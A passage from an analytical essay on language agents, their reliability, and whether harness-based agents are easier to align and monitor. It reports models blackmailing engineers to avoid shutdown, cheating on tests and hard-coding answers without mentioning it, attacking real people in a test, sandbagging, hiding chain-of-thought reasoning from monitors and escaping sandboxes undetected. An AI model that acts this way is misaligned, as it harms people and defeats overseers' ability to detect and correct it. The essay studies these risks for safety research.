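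Naam compares such data with forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the real-world horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The forecasts are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

The size of that gap is questionable because his METR figures are extrapolations and because, as he discusses, some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as given, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then look very short even if it were good at every feasible task. Impossible tasks affect the 50% figures less, and those figures still show a wide gap.

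*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more direct comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use, but the researchers didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on evaluation design, where Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

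Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. It works best when a program can check thousands of attempts quickly, which is possible for a coding exercise but not for a choice of research direction. It is still unclear how far skills learned on the first kind of task carry over to the second. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

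### Average success and consistency

An employer also needs to know whether an agent that did a job well on Monday will do it well again on Tuesday. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate this from average success. If an agent succeeds on task *i* in a fraction *pᵢ* of its attempts, they define its outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

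(2*pᵢ* − 1)²

Two agents can both succeed half the time but differ in consistency. One always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the others, so its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so its consistency is 0. The first is much more useful once its owner has learned which tasks to give it, whereas someone has to check all of the second agent's work.

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures, which fall under four headings:

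| Heading | What Rabanser and colleagues measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, reordered data and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates good answers from bad |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how much harm results |

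A robust agent should respond the same way to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will also be more dependable. Very high accuracy does guarantee some consistency. An agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, because it has too few failures to be very erratic. But its accuracy doesn't show whether it can tell which 5% of its answers are wrong.

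### Learning on the job

People become more reliable partly through practice. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI's inability to do the same is a major obstacle. He spent many hours trying to get models to help with jobs such as editing transcripts. Their first attempts were often passable, but he had no good way to help them improve over time. An employee might also do mediocre work at first, but would learn his preferences, study past failures and make small improvements.

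Patel compares the use of written instructions to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. No student will learn to play this way, however good the notes become.

One reply is that office work is less like playing the saxophone than Patel suggests. Much of what an employee learns in the first few months is facts and procedures, such as who approves a payment, which supplier is always late, and how the boss likes reports laid out. An agent can keep these in files and retrieve them when they matter, as earlier sections described. Unlike an employee, it can also copy them to a thousand other agents at once.

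The experiments by Kim and colleagues give this reply some support. One of their harnesses, which kept a memory of solved criminal cases, mainly made a small model more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally, which an employer would welcome. But another did worse than the original on new kinds of text, so lessons that help with one job can hurt performance on the next.

Patel anticipates a second reply, that a model can learn within a long session. He agrees that a model often gets better at helping with an essay as the conversation goes on, but says it loses that understanding when the session ends. A summary keeps only some of it. Longer contexts would postpone this loss, but the experiments by Sinha and colleagues give reason for caution. Models that answered without reasoning got worse with experience when that experience included their own mistakes. Reasoning prevented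 this decline, though that still falls short of improving with practice.

Developers could instead change the model's weights. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, argued on Patel's podcast that existing training methods would be enough to automate white-collar work if companies collected the right data for each job. Patel doubts that this would work like human learning, because an employee doesn't need a separate training programme for every small part of the job.

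The Harness-Zero experiment by Ye and colleagues supports both of them. Training gave a small model most of the habits it had needed a specialised harness for, but each kind of task required its own harness search, a much stronger model as reviewer and a separate round of training. The harness kept its advantage only in chemistry, where it supplied facts, so notes and tools probably substitute for new weights better when a model lacks knowledge than when it lacks a habit.

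These experiments all involve short tasks, while Patel's objection concerns someone who does the same job for months. Ord's figures also offer some evidence of a difference between people and agents on longer work, since people's success rates fall less than agents' do as tasks become very long. One reason could be that people learn as they work, but it could also be that different tasks are hard for people and for agents.

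## Would AGI built this way be easier to align?

In 2023, several writers who thought language agents might become AGI also thought that AGI built this way would be less dangerous. Their concern was misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, perhaps by seeking power over people. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who made the most detailed case, argue that language agents avoid or reduce three problems that make other kinds of AI hard to align: misspecified rewards, goals that generalise wrongly, and decisions nobody can interpret.

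### Plain-language goals and readable plans

In reinforcement learning, a developer has to turn the goal into a formula that scores the AI's behaviour. Reward misspecification occurs when the AI can score well without doing what the developer wanted. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, because stacking the brick would raise it. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead, which also raised its underside.

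A user can ask a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one. The model has learned from text what stacking means and can distinguish it from flipping the brick over, so nobody has to define the task with a formula.

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, because pursuing that goal also earned reward during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment with many chests and few keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When they moved it to an environment with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to collect only as many keys as it needs, because its underlying language model understands what keys are for.

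Training can also leave a goal ambiguous. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. A user can just tell a language agent which one matters.

The remaining problem is that people often can't tell why a neural network does what it does. In a 2016 match against a Go champion, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that commentators thought was a mistake but turned out to be pivotal. An AI that made plans like that against people would be hard to anticipate. A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in files, and the harness determines how each sentence affects what the agent does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model inside remains opaque. They compare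 it to a human brain, whose neurons we can't read either, although we can usually follow a person's reasons.

One early reader objected that English text in a file need not mean what it appears to mean. For example, a harness could store the opposite of every task and reverse it when it reads the file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that anyone who knew the harness's code could work out the translation. Their reply holds if ordinary code does the reversing. But if the model has learned to use words in an unusual way, the translation is somewhere in its weights, and reading the harness's code won't reveal it.

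They also consider the possibility that a future model, which they call GPT-10, develops goals of its own. If a user asked it to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They think this would be difficult for the model, for these reasons:

1. Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, and it knows nothing about the harness.
2. Its weights don't change while the agent runs.
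3. To pursue a long-term plan, it would therefore have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

As further precautions, they suggest improving agents' memory and tools while keeping the model at about the level of GPT-4. If developers use a stronger model, GPT-4 could rate how dangerous its plans are, or the harness could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

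Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede more about unfamiliar situations. Suppose a language agent is mining the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They see a real danger that the agent would carry on mining, but argue that a person might do the same and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons.

### From 10% to 0.05%

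To estimate how much safer this would make AGI, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from figures that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe into steps and gave each a probability, assuming that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". In one version, they divide the first and third by ten and the second by two, and in a milder version they cut the first and third by 50% and the second by 25%.

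| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Milder reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder than building similar AGI that might | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
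| Product | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Written out, the three products are

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

0.2 × 0.49 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.019

The arithmetic is right, but the reductions are judgements, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the numbers only to make their argument concrete. They also say language agents should lower the estimate by about one order of magnitude, which is much closer to the roughly fivefold reduction in the milder version than to the two-hundredfold reduction in the other.

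Most of the fall comes from the first and third steps. The reduction in the first step and the smaller one in the second both rely on plain-language goals, including constraints such as "Do not harm humans". The reduction in the third relies on readable plans, which would let people, or a weaker AI, detect a power-seeking agent and disable it. If plans aren't readable in a way that allows this, the two results rise to 0.5% and 3.7%. If plans are readable but plain-language goals don't help, they rise to 1% and 4.9%.

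The reductions also probably shouldn't multiply so neatly. The third step applies only to worlds where some AGI systems seek power despite their instructions. A likely reason would be that the text in the model's files doesn't really govern its behavior. In that case, its stored plans would be a poor guide to what it would do, so being able to read them would help little in the cases where the calculation most relies on it.

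The revised figures also include a judgement about how likely people are to build AGI this way. If *q* is the probability that they do, and *r* is the risk of catastrophe if they do, the overall risk is

*q* × *r* + (1 − *q*) × 10%

assuming that other kinds of AGI keep Carlsmith's figure. Even if language agents carried no risk at all (*r* = 0), an overall risk of 0.05% would require *q* to be at least 99.5%. The milder figure of 1.9% would require about 81%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had reasons to expect wide use: language agents would be more capable, people could talk to them, and buyers would prefer systems they could understand. Language agents have indeed spread quickly. But *q* has to count only agents with the properties that the safety argument relies on, and most current agents lack some of them.

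### Agency from the harness or from training

Herd proposed a practical version of the idea, called natural-language alignment. A developer would write ethical goals next to the user's task, and the harness would repeat them often enough to keep them in the context. Separate calls to the model would check each plan for harm before the agent acted. Herd was optimistic mainly because this would take little extra work and would apply to systems people were going to build anyway, whereas many other proposals require developers to train AI differently.

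Herd didn't think it was a complete solution. He expected agents to produce far more text than people could read, and thought an agent's interpretation of its goals might drift as it learned. A developer could add the goal of keeping its goals stable, but Herd noted that this might conflict with letting users inspect and change them. His rough estimate was a 50% chance that the approach would fail.

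Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, made a related case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He describes a language agent as a set of model calls, each of which solves a task people understand and passes on results people can read. The model's understanding of what a person would approve of influences the agent's behaviour at every step. A good harness would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thinks this reduces the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect hidden goals, because he thinks the risk depends on the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.

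Kim and colleagues' harness experiments only partly support the point about weaker models, because a larger model usually helped more on hard questions than a better harness did.

Christiano also argued that if companies spent billions on models and little on harnesses, easy improvements to harnesses would pile up, and someone could later make them all at once. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later on, when time would be more valuable. He was still hesitant about deliberately accelerating agents, because their success would also attract investment to AI in general.

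Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would keep this readable form. He expected developers to train them end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding the final result, and thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop if people wanted to align it. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He expected written reasoning and tool use to give models a growing advantage over immediate answers. Christiano was right about the value of reasoning and tools, but Habryka was closer to right about training, since developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning to improve both.

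The disagreement is easier to see with a distinction from *On the future of language models*, an essay that asks where an agent's goal-directed behaviour, or agency, comes from. It gives three possible sources:

- **Imitation:** the model predicts what a person or character from its training text would do.
- **Training:** developers fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights until it does well at some task, and the ability to pursue goals helps with almost any task.
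- **The harness:** a prompt states a goal and asks for a plan, and ordinary code turns the answer into further prompts.

The essay considers imitation mostly a side issue. Agency from training is the frightening kind, because developers may not know which goals they have selected for. Agency from the harness is promising, because people can read the agent's deliberate thoughts and rewrite its goals. Mixing the two is risky, because a model that has acquired its own goals in training may have a reason to misrepresent its thoughts, which would make the readable text less trustworthy.

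*On the future of language models* therefore recommends fine-tuning models to give helpful, truthful answers but not to achieve large results in the world. It also says that testing harness designs on a wide variety of tasks seems acceptable, but that a long automated search on one narrow set of tasks could produce a harness that pursues a goal none of its messages mention. Some of the harness searches described earlier were this narrow, but they produced ordinary code, so people could trace a failure to a particular rule.

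The essay acknowledges that developers might not follow this advice, because a harness designed by people to be readable could be outperformed by an agent trained as a whole. Sutton's "bitter lesson" from the history of AI is that general methods using more computation eventually overtake methods that build in human knowledge. The essay suggests that a search could be limited to readable harnesses, and that developers might accept some loss of performance for transparency. Both are possible, but they depend on developers choosing transparency when their competitors may not.

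### How the premises compare with current agents

Later developments have weakened the reply about GPT-10 the most. Developers now train models to act as agents, so much of an agent's agency comes from training. They also don't hide the agent's existence in their products. For example, the instructions and tool list in a Codex prompt make clear that the model's output will run commands on someone's computer.

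Even without such a prompt, a capable model could probably work this out. One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's critics imagined a prompt that asks for a solution and lists several ideas that have already failed. If the model would have tried those same ideas first, it can infer that a program is calling it in a loop. The same critic pointed out that a model need not store a hidden plan in memory, where people could find it. If it would arrive at the same plan whenever it saw a similar situation, it could work the plan out again on each call.

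Users can't read everything that harnesses store, either. Codex's compacted histories, for example, include an encrypted item. The developer may be able to read this material, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present readability as a feature of the architecture. They treat the files as readable by anyone who looks at them, whereas in practice this depends on who has access.

The argument about Lego bricks holds up better. People routinely use a sentence or two to give agents jobs that nobody could turn into a formula, and the agents usually understand what they mean. But developers still use reward formulas to train the model, so the problem of misspecification has moved from individual tasks to training, where a badly chosen reward can affect every agent that runs on the model. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for example, may learn to satisfy the tests instead of fixing the program.

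Similarly, in the keys and chests example, a language model knows that a spare key is useless when there are no chests left. This knowledge prevents failures that come from not understanding the goal, which is an improvement over earlier AI. But a model can still understand exactly what the user wants and do something else because of a habit or goal it picked up in training.

Readable plans are still a partial safeguard. People can inspect an agent's commands, file changes and to-do lists, and a harness can block an action before it happens. This doesn't establish how well the model's written reasoning reflects the causes of its behaviour, which has to be tested experimentally.

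On this evidence, the tenfold reductions look far too large. A modest reduction in the first step is easier to defend, because people can at least tell an agent what they want. Halving Carlsmith's first figure and keeping the rest unchanged would give a risk of about 5%. That is also a guess, but it doesn't depend on the model being unaware that it is an agent.

### What instructions and training each achieve

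In 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, and that after Anthropic changed its training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to investigate which kinds of training cause such a change. The most obvious method, training a model on good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test, raised its score on that test but didn't improve its results on separate audits. The model had apparently learned little more than how to handle that sort of scenario.

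Another method worked better even though its examples looked less like the test. In these examples, the model advised a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In the test, the model faced this dilemma itself. Training on the advice cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, probably because good advice has to include reasons, and reasons apply to more situations than an example of the right action does.

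Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. In one experiment, material unrelated to the test cut misbehaviour by a factor of 3.4, and misbehaviour was still falling as they added more.

Later reinforcement learning could in principle erase these gains. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by applying the same reinforcement learning to versions of a small model that had started from different training data. The better-aligned versions kept their lead on all three measures. However, the tasks in this experiment were about harmlessness, so the result is weaker evidence about months of training that rewards a model only for getting work done, which is the kind *On the future of language models* warns against.

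Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another way that text affects a model's values. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, because the specification the documents discussed affected how each model generalised from the same examples of good behaviour.

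These experiments support a version of natural-language alignment that differs from Herd's. Plain-language explanations do seem to help, but here they work as training data that changes the model's weights, not as reminders in the prompt. Training has more influence than a task instruction on how an agent handles everything the instruction leaves out, such as whether it may threaten someone who gets in the way.

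According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic attributes the original misbehaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. If so, the models were imitating characters from their training text, a source of agency that *On the future of language models* considered mostly unimportant.

A system that scores perfectly on one evaluation can still fail in many other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud when acting as autonomous agents.

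### New ideas, attacks and self-modification

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, asked what would happen when the world changed in ways the model's training hadn't covered. He wondered whether an agent that needed a new concept would have to wait for people to invent one, write about it at length, and train a new model on the results. That seemed to him too slow to compete with other kinds of AI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that new concepts appear slowly anyway, so model updates could keep pace. They were more concerned about new facts, which they suggested the agent could find by browsing the web.

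Their reply assumes that people will keep producing the new ideas. The recent mathematical proofs suggest that models can contribute new ideas too, which eases Dai's worry about speed. But this complicates the safety argument, because much of the case for plain-language goals relies on the model and its users sharing familiar concepts. People may find it hard to judge a plan that uses an unfamiliar idea, even if every sentence in the plan is honest.

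Dai also asked about attacks on the model itself. Christiano had worked on a scheme for building a powerful AI from many calls to a weaker one. He worried that some inputs would make the weaker model misbehave, and his proposed defences needed a lot of resources. Dai saw no similar discussion for language agents. The reply was that security matters equally for agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the issue doesn't favour either kind.

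Prompt injection weakens that reply. If an owner can change an agent's goal by writing a sentence, a stranger may be able to do so too.

In *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns*, Stephen Fowler questioned the assumption that models interpret plain language as people do. Some older models reacted bizarrely to particular strings of characters, and malicious text in the training data could give ordinary phrases unexpected effects. He speculated that a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy might lead an agent to behave like Machiavelli. He spent a few hours looking for inconspicuous prompts of this kind in a simple agent and didn't find any.

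Ordinary ambiguity is probably a more common problem. One user reportedly asked Auto-GPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. The user had asked only for a search, though some people would call the extra step initiative. Common sense helps an agent interpret a request, but it isn't enough to work out how far the owner wants the agent to go.

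Fowler's other concerns were about how people develop agents. In 2023, anyone could copy an open-source agent, alter its prompts and publish the result. Designs would spread because people chose to copy them, perhaps to make money, whether or not the designs were safe. An agent with separate, clearly labelled parts is also easier to modify, including by the agent itself. A language agent with access to its own files could open the one containing its goals and change them, which would be hard for an AI whose goals were spread across billions of weights.

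A reader replied that developers can easily prevent much of this by restricting what an agent can read and write, but may not bother. Both points seem right. The restrictions are simple, but they make agents less useful, since many now write their own notes and skills.

### If alignment becomes easy, who benefits?

Suppose the argument succeeds and language agents do what their users ask. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that this could make the world more dangerous:

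1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with people's intentions.
2. They therefore make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. This makes harmful AI more likely, and probably makes the strategy do more harm than good overall.

The second step is hard to dispute, and most of the disagreement is about the third. Yum observes that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, can't be undone, while no benefit of AI is permanent in the same way. Hospitals have to test a cancer detector before they use it, but a criminal can release harmful software immediately. Yum also thinks causing damage is generally easier than sustaining a benefit.

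Yum considers ways to avoid the problem. Developers could limit access to responsible users, but software leaks, and people can pretend to be responsible or change their minds. Developers could also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around refusals. To the objection that malicious groups can already get AI to do what they want, Yum replies that many of them lack the skills, and that even a powerful organisation might be more willing to build a weapon with AI if it could read the system's plans and catch errors.

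In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that there may be a trade-off. The original paper deliberately set misuse aside. But he thinks Yum should compare a world that adopts the strategy with one that continues without it. Yum instead lists good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI and argues that the bad ones are worse. Many of these outcomes, including mass surveillance and better cancer detection, would arrive whether or not anyone solved alignment.

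Yum's list also leaves out a catastrophe from misaligned AI, the outcome the strategy is meant to prevent. He does argue that misaligned systems are often harmless, citing cases such as software that mistranslates a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, not about systems like these.

Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument here, but how much stronger depends on the earlier calculation. If both kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, the strategy improves safety when it lowers the probability of a misalignment catastrophe by more than it raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe. On the milder figures, misalignment risk falls from about 10% to 1.9%, so misuse risk would have to rise by about eight percentage points to cancel the gain. If language agents lower misalignment risk only from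 10% to 9%, a one-point rise in misuse risk would cancel it.

Yum also argues that malicious groups may act on the belief that alignment is easy. If that belief is false, misuse could increase with no offsetting reduction in misalignment. Kirk-Giannini's short reply doesn't address this case.

Refusals complicate both arguments. When a model declines to help with a weapon, its training overrides a plain-language goal. That gives some protection against the users Yum has in mind, at least until they find a way around it or retrain a model whose weights they can download. It also means that the person who writes the goal doesn't fully control the agent, and that the agent's safety depends partly on values that nobody can read in its files.

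## Can people read an agent's plans?

An agent produces three kinds of text, and the argument that readable plans make agents safer depends on which kind people read. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a function that calculates delivery dates. The agent's stored to-do list contains the item "Fix delivery dates around public holidays". In its chain of thought, the model writes that the tests cover only three dates, so returning fixed answers for those dates would be enough to pass. The record of its actions shows an edit that returns those fixed answers, followed by a passing test run.

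| Text | Who writes it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | The model, for its later calls and often for the user | The goal and the intended steps | Reasons, changes of mind, and anything the model never wrote down |
| Chain of thought | The model, before it acts or answers | Intentions, doubts and rejected options | Reasoning that happened only inside the network |
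| Record of actions | The harness | The commands, edits and messages themselves | Why the agent acted, and whether it did a job badly on purpose |

Someone who read only the to-do list would see nothing wrong. The record of actions is the hardest to fake because the harness makes it, but a reader has to know the tests to spot the trick. In the chain of thought, the model describes the trick plainly before making the edit, so most of the research concerns this text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. However, the model could have made the same edit without writing down why.

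### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they change something in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say C.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points elsewhere, such as a note that a professor favours A.
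3. If the model switches to A, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

The score is a simple fraction:

faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

A model's output is partly random, so some switches would have happened without the hint, and a careful experiment has to allow for them.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an influential 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, tested whether models mention hints that sway their answers. One variant reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. Another suggested a wrong answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the models almost never mentioned them and justified their wrong answers on other grounds.

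Those models explained themselves only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the test to models that had learned to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

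These percentages depend heavily on the hint, so it makes little sense to quote a single faithfulness score for a model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may comment on a hint that conflicts with its reasoning and silently accept one that fits.

Some of the most relevant evidence on newer models comes from agents at work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to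 cheat*.

An agent's written reasoning can also mention the important fact and still mislead. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the written justification would have misjudged what the model knew.

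### Why hard tasks bring reasoning into the open

The hint test is severe because a model can copy the professor's answer with hardly any reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies, UK AISI and other organisations, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks require more reasoning. They see this as an opportunity to check models' reasoning for an intent to misbehave.

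The argument depends on how current language models work. They compute each token by passing numbers up through a stack of layers. If there are *L* layers, the model can do at most about *L* steps in which each depends on the one before. It can feed a result from the top of the stack back into the bottom only by producing a token. After *n* tokens, the longest possible chain of steps is roughly *n* × *L*. The written text therefore acts as working memory, much as paper does for someone multiplying two long numbers.

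If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can manage internally, the model has to do some of the planning in text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites supporting experiments by Emmons and colleagues, in which the chain of thought became a necessary part of the computation on sufficiently difficult tasks. On easier tasks, models may still write out their reasoning without needing to, and training can change that tendency.

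This argument does not depend on the chain of thought being fully faithful. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can leave out many influences on an answer and still contain enough to reveal a theft.

However, a long task doesn't necessarily require much incriminating reasoning. An agent might need thousands of words to repair a program but very little thought to decide to leave a fault in it. The length of the task therefore matters less than how much thinking the harmful part requires.

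### How monitorable are current models?

The most direct measurement gives a monitor, usually another language model, a set of runs and counts how many it judges correctly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's tests of this kind, along with a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of bad runs flagged) × (share of good runs cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of bad runs and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flags every run scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

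*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers an easier check that doesn't require examples of misbehaviour. A language model grades each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

Researchers also measure two abilities that could make monitoring fail. The first is solving hard problems without written reasoning. The second, called controllability, is following instructions about what the reasoning text may contain. In a typical test of controllability, the model must solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

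In March 2026, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for its final outputs. OpenAI considered models' ability to control their chains of thought unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point.

GPT-6 Astra changed the picture in September. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

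| Model | Share of chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra could also do much more without writing anything down. UK AISI measures this by how long a strong competition student would need to solve the same mathematics problems. 凤凰网 reports December figures from the institute of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about six minutes for the models tested before it. In September, the institute had estimated 30 minutes for Astra and warned that it might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used different tasks and put the probable range at 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

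The exact number is doubtful, but the jump is probably real. It weakens the argument from hard tasks, because a task must now be harder for that argument to apply.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which researchers told it to evade monitors, so they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. When instructed, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. It had more trouble hiding longer reasoning. When researchers gave it an unrelated mathematics problem to work on secretly during another task, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in its products.

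OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be. But the result would be the same if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much of it. That explanation is harder to rule out than it would have been a year earlier, because monitorability has fallen.

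Watching an agent's actions has limits too. UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45).

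This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate doesn't apply to the public product. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so harder misbehaviour left more evidence, as it does in written reasoning.

### What could make the text less useful

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a study of oversight that the institute published in May 2026, based on 25 expert interviews, a review of research and its own analysis. Overseers can examine a model's internal activity, chain of thought, actions and messages to other agents. The study found that current methods largely work for current systems, but identified more than twenty ways in which they could get worse. Jordan Taylor, who co-wrote the study, described the state of oversight as decent, since people can usually catch an AI that deliberately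 does something bad.

By December the institute was more concerned. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. The weakening has several causes.

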